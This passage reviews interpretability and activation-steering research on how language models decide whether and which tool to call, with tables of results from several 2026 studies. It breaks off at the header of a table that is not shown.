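Steering on ACEBench was less informative about the cause. AMCS raised the four models' average accuracy from 78.0% to 83.8%, while an ordinary difference-of-averages vector raised it to 82.8%. With 100 requests per model, the difference between the two methods is negligible. A push away from calling can improve accuracy in any model that calls too much, whatever the reason, so the success of AMCS doesn't confirm that the models had a constant bias for it to cancel. None of the comparisons uses a random vector of the same length.

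A larger gap in the evidence is that Shi and colleagues don't refit the constant with a changed prompt scaffold. Every prompt in their study has tool descriptions and a template for writing calls, and the fitted constant absorbs anything that pushes every prompt towards a call without passing through the selected features. That influence can be large, because calls practically disappeared when Gong and colleagues removed the template. Shi and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with a bias that the template triggers.

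The weights would still matter in that case, because they determine how the network responds to the template. In both accounts, the model refrains from calling a tool only when the evidence against a call is strong. The accounts differ on whether "intrinsic" is the right word for the model's tendency to call otherwise.

### The lean before post-training

Shi and colleagues found that the model already has the offset before post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. They tested Qwen3.5-4B-Base with the same prompts and a new autoencoder. The chance of a call at m = 0 was 96% in the base model, compared with 89% after post-training. These two values come from different sets of features, so only their direction is comparable.

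This model already tended to call tools before post-training, which slightly reduced the tendency. Across all 3,652 prompts, the call rate fell from 65.9% to 59.2%. On incomplete requests, it fell from 64.2% to 60.4%, but the rate of correct questions rose only from 35.0% to 36.3%, a rise that could be due to chance.

It is unknown why the base model leans towards calling tools. Its training text may have included tool calls, or it may be continuing a prompt that has just described how to write one. The second explanation would fit the strong effect of the format template in Qwen3-8B.

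### What reinforcement learning adds inside the network

Post-training usually has several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning (RL), it writes its own responses, and training reinforces the ones that earn higher rewards. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) compares the base version of Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained with ToolRL, an RL method for tool calling.

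Unlike an ordinary crosscoder, a dedicated-feature crosscoder divides its dictionary into features reserved for the RL model, features reserved for the base model, and shared features. During training, a mask prevents each model from using the other's reserved features. In one version with 8,192 features, each model had 819 reserved features and the other 6,554 were shared. This division is meant to place whatever RL added in the RL model's reserved features.

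Shportko and colleagues trained 48 crosscoders, 36 with reserved features and 12 without. They varied the dictionary size, the number of features active at once, the share reserved for each model, and the penalties on feature strength. They then replaced the model's hidden states with each crosscoder's reconstruction and tested the model on 100 held-out prompts. The RL model's "tool correctness" rose from 19% to an average of 50.1%, a gain of 31.1 points. Gains ranged from 7 to 64 points across the 48 crosscoders, with a standard deviation of 9.7.

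Reconstruction passes everything through the dictionary, so this gain doesn't come from boosting the features that RL added. Crosscoders with no reserved features did about as well (32.9 points, against 30.5). Oddly, the approximation also outperforms the original, which Shportko and colleagues suggest is because reconstruction discards noise. Another possibility is that it pulls hidden states towards those typical of tool prompts, which made up half of the dictionary's training examples.

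The measure is also more lenient than its name implies, because it counts a response as correct if it names any tool listed in the prompt, whether or not that tool suits the request. In one example, the model is given seven list and text utilities and asks the user what the task is. After steering, it invents a user who wants a list split into chunks and calls split_list. The measure scores the question as incorrect and the tool call as correct, although When2Call would reward the question.

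The base model gained 6.8 points (± 5.0) from the same reconstruction, starting from zero. Shportko and colleagues call this capability spillover. But the base model never wrote a call in the required format in any of the 48 runs. It only named tools in ordinary text, so no software could have executed its responses.

### One feature, or many?

A separate steering experiment in the paper supports the "single feature" in the title. Strengthening one layer-13 feature reserved for the RL model raised tool correctness by 65 points on 40 prompts (95% interval 48 to 82). Strengthening a single feature also raised correctness by at least 35 points at seven of the nine layers tested. The layer-13 feature responds mainly to formatting markers, including the one that opens a tool call.

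Steering this feature can therefore greatly increase tool calls, but that doesn't show that RL stored tool use there. The 65-point gain is the best result from many combinations of features and strengths, and Shportko and colleagues haven't repeated it on new prompts. They multiplied the feature's normal contribution by 32 but didn't test whether removing the feature stops the RL model from calling tools. Steering other features produced similar gains, with 62.5 points from 38 shared features and 70 from 33 features of an ordinary crosscoder.

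The paper's conclusion is narrower than its title. Penalising the reserved features reduced the gain from reconstruction, for example from 34.8 to 25.8 points when each model had 5% of the dictionary. Shportko and colleagues infer that information about tools also flows through the shared features, so what RL changed is concentrated in the reserved features but not confined to them. They wrote in their workshop abstract that the RL features "causally mediate" tool calling, but the paper's abstract uses only "mediate". They add in the paper that the experiments measure how readily the model writes calls, and that the base model may be able to use tools if prompted well.

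Work outside tool use also suggests that RL mostly reuses the base model's existing features. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026), Shi, Han and colleagues trained two base models on the same mathematical data with either supervised fine-tuning or RL. Fine-tuning quickly added many specialised features, whereas RL made smaller changes and largely preserved the base model's features. If tool training works the same way, RL may mainly change how strongly existing features lead to a call, rather than create new features.

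### What the reward teaches

Behavioural experiments show that RL can also create new calling habits. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained a model on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematical problems, which benefit from running code. They headed every factual question with a line that named a web index as the source but carried no information about whether a search was necessary. They then measured how often the model searched the web on mathematical problems, with and without the line.

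| Training | DeepMath, line present / absent (%) | GSM8K, line present / absent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 / 0.4 | 0.1 / 0.0 |
| RL without the line | 2.1 / 2.4 | 1.5 / 0.1 |
| RL with the line | 22.6 / 2.7 | 40.1 / 0.9 |
| RL with the line and a penalty for unneeded calls | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.2 / 0.2 |

The untrained model almost never searched, so these needless searches came from RL. They also depended on a detail of the prompt, so a tendency in the weights may show up only under a particular scaffold. The penalty reduced the reward by 0.5 for each call that another language model judged unnecessary.

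Irrelevant lines didn't always have this effect. Yang and colleagues also attached programming-related lines to the mathematical problems, and these caused few extra code calls on factual questions. The model had improved at factual questions during training but hardly at mathematics, so they suggest that a false association forms only with a tool the model has learned to use well. The line's meaning also mattered, as programming-related lines attached to the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points.

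Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, attribute unneeded tool calls to rewards that depend only on the final answer, since these don't penalize extra calls. They compared models on school-level problems that each model could usually solve without tools. Four RL-trained models averaged 1.42 calls per problem, and six general open-weight models averaged 0.86. But one of the RL-trained models, ReTool-32B, made 3.09 calls per problem and the other three averaged 0.87, so the comparison doesn't show that RL generally increases calling. Their training experiments are better evidence that the reward matters. When the reward also took tool efficiency into account, tool use fell by 66.7% in a 7B model and 60.7% in a 32B model, with no loss of accuracy.

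Rewarding only the answer doesn't always lead to more calls. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model rewarded only for accuracy stayed at about one call per example. A model first rewarded for its tool use made three to five, and kept doing so after that reward ended. When training does increase calls, the extra calls may be needed. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) reports that RL after supervised fine-tuning raised calls on a number puzzle from less than one to about one per attempt, and accuracy improved.

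These results are compatible with an offset in the base model. Pretraining could give a model a tendency to call tools whenever the scaffold shows it how, and later rewards could strengthen, weaken or redirect that tendency. Zeng and colleagues offer a competing explanation. They found that calls don't decline as a model's success without tools rises, and infer that models call too often because they inaccurately estimate what they can answer without tools. Cheng and colleagues' probes suggest that information about whether a tool is needed is often present in the model but doesn't affect the decision, which would produce the same pattern of calls.

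Measuring Shi and colleagues' offset at several points in one training run, with the same features and at least two scaffolds, would separate the effect of the weights from that of the prompt. It would also show whether RL changes the offset itself or the features that feed into the margin.

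## Can the readiness to call be raised or lowered from inside?

A developer can make a model call tools more or less often by retraining it, rewording the prompt or steering it. The strength of steering can be changed from one request to the next. Gong and colleagues' tool-call vector and Shi and colleagues' AMCS are two examples of steering. Three other methods take their vectors from different places, so they also help to show whether the network has one direction for calling tools or several that depend on the domain and the position in the text.

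### Steering at a heading

In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) had models write their answers in labelled steps. Each step opens with three hash signs, called the heading anchor, and a label: Reasoning, Code, Search, AskUser (a question to the user) or Final Response. A label must follow the anchor, so the model chooses between further reasoning and a tool at a single token. Chen and colleagues chose this position because they could intervene there and leave the rest of the text alone. The anchors are in the model's response rather than the prompt, so the model writes several of them in one task.

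To construct the vectors, they had GPT-4o write complete solutions to 60 training problems, ran each model over these texts and recorded the hidden states at the anchors. For each tool k they computed

v_k = average of (h_Reasoning − h_k),

where the two h's are the average states, within one solution, at the anchors before "Reasoning" and before the tool's label. The vector points from the tool heading to the Reasoning heading, so adding it discourages the tool. They added it once at each anchor, in a layer about halfway up the network.

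Chen and colleagues tested steering on the SMART benchmark. They used the Code vector on Math problems, which often need no tool; the Search vector on Time questions, which require current information; and the AskUser vector on Intention requests, which lack details that only the user can supply. The table shows the average number of tool calls per problem and the accuracy, before and after steering.

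| Model | Math: calls | Math: accuracy (%) | Time: calls | Time: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.90 → 0.56 | 13.3 → 11.8 | 1.67 → 1.12 | 49 → 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.93 → 0.35 | 51.0 → 48.3 | 2.05 → 1.50 | 56 → 45 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 2.35 → 0.52 | 46.0 → 43.5 | 1.19 → 1.20 | 59 → 47 |
| Mistral-Small (24B) | 1.55 → 0.13 | 76.0 → 65.4 | 1.73 → 1.48 | 62 → 49 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.53 → 0.82 | 67.5 → 63.2 | 2.08 → 1.90 | 63 → 49 |

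Suppression worked best on Math, where it removed 77% to 92% of calls. Mistral-Small lost more than ten points of accuracy, but four other models lost less than five, so many of their calls were probably redundant.

Chen and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy on Time to the loss of searches that the models needed, but this explanation doesn't fit the results well. Mistral-Nemo searched as often as before and still lost 12 points, while Mistral-7B, which gave up the largest share of its searches, lost the least accuracy. They also tried the opposite intervention, removing the vector's direction from the hidden state at each anchor. All five models then searched more, yet their accuracy on Time fell by 9 to 15 points. Intervening at the anchors therefore seems to lower accuracy in some way other than by changing the number of searches, perhaps by worsening the queries or the use of the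 results. Similarly, on Intention, Llama-3.1-8B asked the user more questions after the removal (4.20 per request instead of 3.77), but one of its two scores for recovering the missing details fell from 54.8 to 15.5.

### Setting the call rate

Heading vectors require an unusual answer format. The same group then turned to the models' ordinary tool-calling formats. Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, scored each request q by the model's own readiness to call,

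s(q) = log p(opening marker | prompt containing q),

which takes one pass through the network and no written answer. They then subtracted the average hidden state of the lowest-scoring tenth of requests from that of the highest-scoring tenth, at the last prompt token:

v = average of h (top 10%) − average of h (bottom 10%).

The requests were factual questions, arithmetic problems, and puzzles about sorting words or working out dates. The available tools were web search, a calculator and Python. The researchers picked the top and bottom tenths within each type of request. Otherwise, v might mainly have separated the types that lead to calls from those that don't.

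During steering, they added αv at every position of one layer (layer 22 in Qwen3-4B). They tested three Qwen3 models, Gemma-4-E4B and GPT-OSS-20B, and bypassed the written reasoning of models that normally reason first. The results therefore add nothing to Esakkiraja and colleagues' findings on steering during reasoning.

The call rate rose steadily with α. Without steering, it ranged from 7% in Qwen3-4B to 83% in the largest Qwen model. At α = −2 it was zero in all five models, and at α = +2 it was 100% in four of them and 82% in Qwen3-4B. When Qwen3-4B had only one tool, its call rate rose from near zero at α = −2 to between 79% and 100% at α = +3, depending on the tool. The probability of the opening marker changed by about sixteen powers of ten between α = −4 and α = +4, and about 80% of that change, on a log scale, occurred between −2 and +2.

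Task success is known only for live web search on PopQA, a set of factual questions. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 29% without searching to 56% at about 1.1 searches per question, and adding a prompt that encouraged searching brought it to 58%. However, the 200 test questions came from the tenth of PopQA with the least-known subjects, where a model is likely to gain the most from searching, so anything that made the model search would probably have raised accuracy. The result shows that the induced calls work, but not what steering does on a mixture of tasks where many calls are needless.

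Another experiment helps show whether the extra calls go to the right questions. Chen and colleagues used questions about subjects ranging from popular to obscure, assuming that models know less about obscure ones. In unsteered Qwen3-4B, the probability of the marker hardly depended on popularity. With positive steering, the new calls were concentrated on obscure subjects. Popularity is only a proxy for what this model knows, but the pattern suggests that steering can bring out a distinction that the unsteered model's calls don't show.

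They also argue that v itself carries this distinction. Gemma searched on 95% of obscure questions and 69% of popular ones. After they removed the hidden state's component along v, it searched on 99% and 97%, which shrank the gap from 26 points to 2. But two rates this close to 100% can't differ by much, whatever raised them. A better test would remove the variation along v while keeping the overall call rate near its original level.

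Removing v, a direction that promotes calls, produced more calls in both models that Chen and colleagues examined, because the average state in each has a negative component along v. Setting this component to zero therefore moves the state towards a call. On a mixed set of 150 questions, the removal raised the call rate from 5% to 11% in Qwen3-4B and from 37% to 90% in Gemma.

They then clamped the component along v, setting it to the same chosen value for every request. As this value rose from two standard deviations below the average to three above it, Gemma's call rate rose from 1% to 100%, but Qwen3-4B's rose only from 1% to 16%. Chen and colleagues suggest that clamping removes differences between requests that also affect the decision. Another possibility is that clamping moved the state less than steering did. At α = +2, steering moves the state by twice the distance between the averages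 of the two extreme groups, which could well be more than three standard deviations.

### Deciding which way to push

A fixed α pushes every request in the same direction. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ASA*, give two reasons why this isn't enough. A push towards calling also produces calls on requests that don't need one. And if the direction differs between domains, a shared vector contains parts that are irrelevant to the request and may lead to a wrong tool name.

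Wang and colleagues ran their main test on the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. The percentages they report correspond to 96 requests that need a tool and 96 that don't. Without steering, the model called a tool on 11 of the requests that needed one and 14 of those that didn't, so its calls bore no useful relation to need. Yet a linear probe at layer 18 separated the two groups almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9996. They call this the "lazy agent" failure, in which the model encodes the need for a tool but doesn't act on it. However, they took the requests from public collections and labelled them by rule, not by whether this model failed without a tool, so the probe may be detecting the type of request rather than whether the model needs a tool.

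ASA, short for Activation Steering Adapter, changes the hidden state once, at the last prompt token. A router, which is another linear classifier, first assigns the request to mathematics, code, search or translation. That domain's own probe then estimates the probability p that a tool is needed. The steering vector combines a domain vector with a shared one, each a difference of averages scaled to length 1:

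u = v_domain + β v_shared, and then h′ = h + gαu.

The gate g is +1 if p is above a threshold τ, −1 if p is below 1 − τ, and 0 in between. With τ = 0.6, for example, ASA would push towards a call at p = 0.8, push away from one at p = 0.1, and leave the state unchanged at p = 0.5.

The table gives the number of calls for the complete method at α = 4 and for versions with one part changed. A call is usable if it has a valid format, a permitted tool name and valid arguments.

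| Version | Needed calls made (of 96) | Of these, usable | Unneeded calls made (of 96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 11 | 10 | 14 |
| Complete ASA | 34 | 27 | 5 |
| Correct domain supplied | 34 | 27 | 1 |
| Shared vector only | 38 | 31 | 8 |
| Domain vector only | 12 | 11 | 21 |
| Mismatched domain vector | 41 | 32 | 11 |
| No gate | 35 | 28 | 48 |
| Random vector | 10 | 9 | 8 |

The results support the first of Wang and colleagues' two reasons. Without the gate, unneeded calls rose from 5 to 48, while needed calls barely changed. Strangely, the ungated push produced more calls on requests that didn't need a tool than on those that did.

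They give little support to the second. The shared vector alone produced slightly more usable calls than the complete method, but also three more unneeded ones. With so few requests, neither difference means much. Mismatched domain vectors did about as well as the right ones.

Rewording the prompt was much less selective. When Wang and colleagues added worked examples to the prompt, the model made 20 needed and 26 unneeded calls. Without a system prompt, it made none. With LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, it made 56 needed and 44 unneeded calls. The comparison somewhat favours ASA, because its gate uses probes trained on labelled requests to decide when a call is appropriate, whereas a prompt leaves that decision to the model.

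Wang and colleagues report results at the best steering strength for each domain, but the effect on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model still varied greatly. The share of needed calls that the model made rose from 29% to 96% in mathematics but only from 21% to 46% in search, and in translation it was close to 100% before steering. Qwen2.5-0.5B made no calls with or without steering, so they conclude that steering can't supply an ability the model lacks.

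### What random vectors show, and what strong steering breaks

In ASA's test, a random vector left the number of needed calls almost unchanged, so the rise from 11 to 34 depends on the direction of ASA's vector. But the random vector also cut unneeded calls from 14 to 8, so part of the reduction with ASA's vector may come from disturbing the state in any direction.

In the heading study, Chen and colleagues compared several vectors of equal length on 200 Math problems with Llama-3.1-70B. The model made 0.24 calls per problem with the heading vector, 1.68 with a random vector and 1.76 with the weights of a probe trained on shuffled labels. Chen and colleagues give no unsteered figure for these problems, but the same model made 3.53 calls per Math problem in the main experiment, so the random vector may also have removed many calls. They report no random control for the call-rate vector.

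The same comparison shows that the best direction for reading a signal may be a poor one for steering. A trained probe separated Code headings from Reasoning headings perfectly (AUROC 1.000, versus 0.945 for the heading vector), but the model still made 1.24 calls per problem when steered along the probe's weights.

Steering too strongly can damage the calls. With ASA at α = 4, the share of calls with a permitted tool name fell from 96% to 74%, though some of this drop may arise because the model now attempts calls on harder requests. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B produced malformed calls at α = +3 in the setting where it already called most readily, and that Gemma and GPT-OSS-20B sometimes named tools that didn't exist when strongly steered. Stronger steering also doesn't always have a larger effect. At layer 27 of Qwen3-4B, α = −2 lowered the marker's log-probability by 11.6,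 but α = −4 lowered it by only 3.9.

### One direction or several?

In the heading study, the vectors for Code, Search and AskUser had cosine similarities of 0.32 to 0.64, with Code and Search the closest pair in every model. Chen and colleagues also selected the 10% of hidden-state dimensions with the largest values in each vector. For any two tools, only 11% to 23% of the dimensions selected for either were selected for both. They conclude that different tools have largely distinct internal signatures.

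Neither measure is conclusive. Two random selections of a tenth would share about 5%, so the observed overlap is two to four times what chance would produce. The cosines, on the other hand, may overstate the similarity, because every vector starts from a Reasoning state. If the states for Reasoning, Code and Search were all equally far apart, the Code and Search vectors would form two sides of an equilateral triangle and have a cosine of 0.5, even if the tools had nothing in common. Steering searches with the Code vector would be a more direct test, but in the main experiments each domain was steered only with its own vector.

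Chen and colleagues also checked whether unsteered states line up with these vectors. States at Reasoning headings were nearly perpendicular to them. States at tool headings mostly pointed the opposite way, as expected, but were widely spread and often fell into two groups, so there was no single "tool use" position along the line. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because tools are described in the prompt rather than stored in the weights. Given these alignments, removing the direction should hardly affect the Reasoning states and should move most tool states towards Reasoning, yet in the removal experiment tool use increased in every model and domain. They acknowledge that their analysis doesn't explain this.

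ASA's domain vectors are even less alike, with cosines from 0.03 between search and translation to 0.42 between code and translation. Wang and colleagues take this as a reason to keep the vectors separate. But the mismatched vectors worked in their experiment, so differences in direction don't necessarily affect behaviour.

A simple model shows how both findings can hold. Suppose the vector for each domain i consists of a shared part c, which promotes calls, and a part d_i that is specific to the domain:

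v_i = c + d_i.

If the specific parts d are perpendicular to c and to one another and have equal lengths, the cosine between two such vectors is |c|² / (|c|² + |d|²). At a cosine of 0.3, the shared part makes up 30% of a vector's squared length, but adding the vector in the wrong domain still adds all of c. Averaging four of these vectors keeps c and cuts the squared length of the specific part to a quarter, which raises the shared part to 63%. This would explain why ASA's shared vector produced most of the effect. It doesn't explain why the domain vectors performed so badly alone, although they may have been too noisy, since Wang and colleagues estimated them from 320 examples across four domains.

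The call-rate study provides the best evidence for a shared part. Chen and colleagues applied the vector from their three tools to six others: translation, weather, unit conversion, email, database queries and share prices. At α = −2, it lowered the marker's log-probability by 20 to 27, compared with 17 to 23 for vectors made from each tool's own requests and scaled to the same length. The shared vector had the larger effect for every tool except database queries. The tools' own vectors may be weaker because they also encode topic. For example, a vector that separates weather requests from unrelated ones partly represents the weather. The test covered only suppression, and it didn't include a random vector, so we don't know how much any disturbance of that size would lower the probability of a particular token.

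Steering the call rate also left the choice of tool mostly unchanged. At α = +2, all of Qwen3-4B's calls on factual questions went to the search engine, 99% of those on arithmetic went to the calculator, and 90% of those on the puzzles went to Python. Wu and colleagues change the choice of tool with a different vector, the difference between the model's average states for two tools.

Within one prompt format, the evidence favours a direction for calling that tools share, though a vector derived from a single tool also seems to contain parts specific to that tool. It is less certain that the direction is the same in every format and at every position. In the heading study, Chen and colleagues applied Llama-3.1-8B's Code vector to prompts that required actions in JSON, with no headings, and it still removed 64% of tool calls with almost no loss of accuracy. It also removed 56% to 92% of calls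 when they renamed the Code heading, so it does more than suppress one word. But a vector taken from the JSON format removed only 16% of calls in the heading format. In its own format, it removed 72.9% of calls but broke so many of the model's outputs that accuracy fell from 33% to 1%.

The group's two studies have no model in common, and neither compares a vector from a heading with one from the last prompt token.

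## How is the choice among tools represented, and can it be switched?

Chen and colleagues' steering changed how often Qwen3-4B called a tool but mostly not which tool it called, so the choice among tools seems to depend on something other than the readiness to call. Wu and colleagues looked for what determines the choice in 12 instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families (270 million to 27 billion parameters) and in six base models. They first published their results in May 2026 and have since lowered several of the main figures.

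Because their prompts already contain the opening of the call, the first token the model writes is the start of a tool's name.

### Tool vectors

The main list has 15 tools, including get_weather, calculate, send_email and play_music. For each tool t, Wu and colleagues ran the model on two or three requests that clearly call for it and averaged the hidden states at the last prompt token:

v_t = average of h over the example requests for tool t.

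The method picks the tool whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the hidden state of a new request. It needs no training beyond averaging.

All the vectors are similar because their prompts differ only in the request. With 200 services from ToolBench, the average cosine between two tool vectors was 0.96 in Gemma-3-4B and 0.79 in Qwen3-4B, so the readout depends on fairly small differences. The 15 vectors of the main list vary mostly along 10 or 11 of the 14 directions they could span. This compactness isn't specific to tools, since averages for 15 unrelated subjects, such as Roman history and quantum physics, varied mostly along only seven to nine directions under the same prompt. The order of the tools matters little, as a tool's identity accounts for more than four times as much of the variation as its place in the list.

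Here is how the readout compares with the models' own answers on BFCL requests with about four candidate tools each. Random guessing would be right about 29% of the time.

| Model | Model writes the correct tool (%) | Nearest vector is the correct tool (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B base | 2 | 69 |
| Gemma-3-4B base | 3 | 75 |
| Gemma-3-12B base | 5 | 61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 10 | 82 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 92 | 74 |
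| Gemma-3-12B | 95 | 66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90 | 53 |
| Sentence encoder, request only | – | 81 |

The base models seem to represent the right tool long before they can write its name. In an earlier abstract, Wu and colleagues suggested that pretraining forms the representation and instruction tuning later connects it to the output. Trouble with the JSON format doesn't explain the gap in the two smaller Gemma base models, since giving them the start of the call didn't help. Not all base models show this gap, however. The base version of Qwen3-4B wrote the correct name for 58% of requests, and for 80% when given the start of the call.

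In the last row of the table, only one model's readout beats the sentence encoder, which weakens the case further. In the instruction-tuned models, the readout is also much less accurate than the model itself, so the nearest vector misses much of the information the model uses to choose a tool.

Tool vectors from the base version of Gemma-3-4B can be used to decode the instruction-tuned version's hidden states, and vice versa. At two middle layers, swapping the vectors kept 78% to 93% of the accuracy each version reached with its own. Instruction tuning thus leaves much of the arrangement in place, whether it encodes tools or topics.

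### Topic or choice?

The example requests for get_weather are all about the weather, so its vector may represent the weather rather than the tool. The difference matters because Wu and colleagues also use the gap between the two highest similarities to flag possible errors and, in one trial, used the readout to override the model's calls.

To separate the topic of the request from the model's choice of tool, one experiment kept the request fixed and deleted the tool it asks for. Suppose a user asks about the weather in Tokyo and get_weather is missing from the list, so the model names the search tool instead. If the hidden state reflected only the request, it would be the same with and without get_weather, and would predict the replacement equally well in both cases.

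They ran this test on 15 requests in each of three models (Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B). In 35 of the 45 cases, the model named another tool from the list. At the last layer, the nearest of the 14 remaining vectors matched that replacement in 22 cases after the deletion and 7 before it. At a middle layer, it matched in 16 cases after and 8 before.

The last-layer result is less surprising, because the model is about to produce the first token of the tool's name from that state. The middle-layer result is better evidence that the state depends on which tools are available, but the vectors still identified fewer than half of the replacements, and the number of requests is small. Much of what the vectors detect is probably still the topic of the request, although a probe could also tell airline tools apart in recorded conversations, where the requests share a subject.

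### What kind of tool a request demands

In their October 2026 study, Choo and colleagues use only the request, with no tool list. They label whether each request needs outside information, further processing, or a change to an external system, and these three yes-or-no labels combine into eight classes. For example, "What is Cristiano Ronaldo's current club?" needs only outside information, while a request to pay the highest utility bill due this month needs all three.

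Half of the training requests make it hard for a probe to rely on topic. They come from 210 scenarios in 25 domains, and each scenario has one request for every class, so the domain doesn't predict the label. Five domains appear only in the test. The other half comes from existing benchmarks, where some classes are associated with particular sources and styles, so a probe could still use those as shortcuts.

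In Llama-3.1-8B, probes best detected a need for further processing at layer 7 of 32, for outside information at layer 14, and for external changes at layer 16. The kind of tool a request needs can therefore be read by the middle of the network. The three probes' weight vectors are nearly perpendicular, with cosines between −0.03 and 0.02, but Choo and colleagues don't take this as proof that the three properties are independent.

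Misleading wording hurt some probes more than others. On requests written to suggest the wrong label, the Llama probes were right about external changes 97% of the time, about outside information 73% and about further processing 67%. The score for external changes is high partly because a request gets that label only if it contains an explicit verb for making a change, so "find a hotel" doesn't count even if the user plans to book one.

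The same property was the easiest for the model to report. When asked directly, Llama classified external changes correctly for 98% of the ordinary test requests, compared with 99% for the probe. For outside information, Llama was correct 79% of the time and the probe 97%. Much of the gap between the probes' accuracy and Llama's therefore comes from classifying whether the answer is already available.

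Choo and colleagues didn't change any hidden state or let the models call tools, so we don't know whether the models use this information to choose. They discuss their work alongside *Chain-of-Tools* (2025), in which Mengsong Wu and colleagues built a system that lets frozen models (models whose weights don't change) use many unfamiliar tools. According to Choo and colleagues, that system uses hidden states to decide when to trigger a tool.

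### Switching one tool for another

Tool vectors allow a more direct test than reading. If v_a and v_b are the vectors for two tools, adding their difference should move the model from tool a to tool b:

h′ = h + α(v_b − v_a).

Wu and colleagues make this change once, at the last prompt token, after the last layer. Their 15 tools give 210 ordered pairs of source and target. They built the vectors from two requests per tool and tested them on a third request, with α = 0.7.

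With steering, the eight instruction-tuned models with at least 4 billion parameters wrote the target tool's full name in 56% to 78% of the 210 pairs. Without it, they named the target in at most 3 pairs. In depth tests on three of these models, a random vector of the same length never made a model name the target more than three times. Smaller models were harder to steer. Gemma-3-1B switched in 31% of pairs, and Gemma-3-270M stayed at the 7% expected from guessing.

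The effect sets in abruptly. Counting only the first token of the name, none of the 20 test pairs switched at α = 0.3 in the eight larger models, and between 85% and 100% switched at α = 0.7. We should expect such a threshold after the last layer, where the logits depend almost linearly on the hidden state. Suppose the source's name leads by 20 logits on its own average state, and the target's name leads by the same amount on its own. The source's lead at strength α is then about 20 − 40α, which reaches zero at α = 0.5, halfway between the two averages. The measured thresholds lie between 0.50 and 0.61.

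The success rate depends on the choice of example requests, and the main figures are somewhat favourable. When Wu and colleagues held out each of the three requests in turn, Gemma-3-4B switched in 80, 104 and 119 of the 210 pairs, and the main result uses the arrangement that gave 119. Randomly drawn pairs of example requests also did worse than the original ones in all three models they checked, averaging 96 switches for Gemma-3-4B.

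### Why four tools are nearly out of reach

Most of the remaining failures involve get_weather, get_stock_price, get_news and get_directions, whose names all begin with the token "get". Wu and colleagues add the vector after the last layer, so later positions cannot attend to the change and it affects only the first output token. Once the model has written "get", it completes the name as it would have without steering.

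One test steered Gemma-3-4B toward get_directions on the request "Help me with dinner tonight". Steering produced "get", but the model then completed the name as get_weather. It would have done the same if the target had been get_news, so for any one request, steering can reach at most one of the four tools.

This limits the number of successes as follows:

- Eleven tools have a first token of their own. Each can be the target from 14 sources, which gives 11 × 14 = 154 possible switches.
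- Each of these eleven tools, as a source, can reach one "get" tool at most, which adds 11.
- A request for a "get" tool returns to its own tool after "get", so switches among the four add none.

The maximum is therefore 165 of 210 pairs, or 79%. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-14B both reached 163, so the shared token accounts for nearly all of their failures. Gemma-3-4B reached only 118 and Llama-3.1-8B 126, so they also failed for other reasons. When the tools were renamed so that every name started with a different token, Gemma-3-4B switched in 187 pairs, Qwen3-4B in 188 and Llama-3.1-8B in 165.

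The limit is empirical. A model could in principle continue differently after "get", but in 182 of the 185 cases where the steered and unsteered outputs had the same first token, the rest of the output was also identical.

### Why the reported success rate fell

An abstract by Wu and colleagues on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 reports success rates of 77% to 100%. The earlier versions used looser scoring, which counted a switch if the output matched the first token of the target's name or, in results labelled "exact", its first five characters. Under the first-token rule, get_weather counts as a success when the target is get_news.

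Wu and colleagues have since scored the same outputs by both the first token and the full name. The table compares these scores with an earlier run that used fewer pairs.

| Model | Earlier run, first token (%) | 210 pairs, first token (%) | 210 pairs, full name (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 96 | 83 | 56 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 97 | 100 | 73 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 100 | 100 | 78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 93 | 88 | 71 |
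| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 98 | 77 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97 | 99 | 78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93 | 100 | 73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83 | 81 | 60 |

Requiring the full name lowered every model's score by 17 to 27 points. The larger test with new requests lowered Gemma-3-4B's score by 13 points but changed the others by no more than seven. Most of the drop therefore comes from the scoring change, and the models behave much as they did before. For an application, the full name is the relevant measure, because software can't call a tool from a partial name.

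### Real services, similar tools and long lists

Tool names in real collections often start the same way. The ToolBench list has three services from each of five domains, and the names within a domain start with the same token. On 30 pairs from different domains, the eight larger models reached the right domain in 87% to 100% of cases but wrote the target's full name in only 23% to 37%. Guessing would get the domain right in 20% of cases and the full name in 7%.

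Wu and colleagues then built a vector from domain averages only, with no information about individual services. In three models, it gave the same output as the ordinary steering vector in 88 of 90 trials. Steering never worked between two services in the same domain. So on this list, steering determines the domain but not the service within it.

These ToolBench tests reuse the example requests. With new wordings, the three models switched to the target service in 6 to 10 of 30 pairs. On τ-bench's airline and retail tools, they switched to the target in 8 to 19 of 30, whereas random vectors caused this switch at most once.

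Steering also gets harder as tools become more alike. When steered among ten similar sports services, Gemma-3-4B always named a listed tool but never the target. In a set of 12 pairs with four trials each, steering between weather and share prices worked every time in all three models, while steering from send_email to send_message never worked. Those two names share their first word, so the first-token limit may be part of the reason. But steering also worked only half the time for pairs with quite different names, such as search_web and lookup_online.

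A larger test on MetaTool, with ten candidate tools per request, found a weaker effect. The three models switched tools in 64% to 68% of 995 requests. The rate was 47% to 57% among the third of pairs whose vectors were most similar, and 67% to 84% among the least similar third.

Long lists cause another large drop. The table gives the full-name success rate on 60 pairs (20 for the shortest list).

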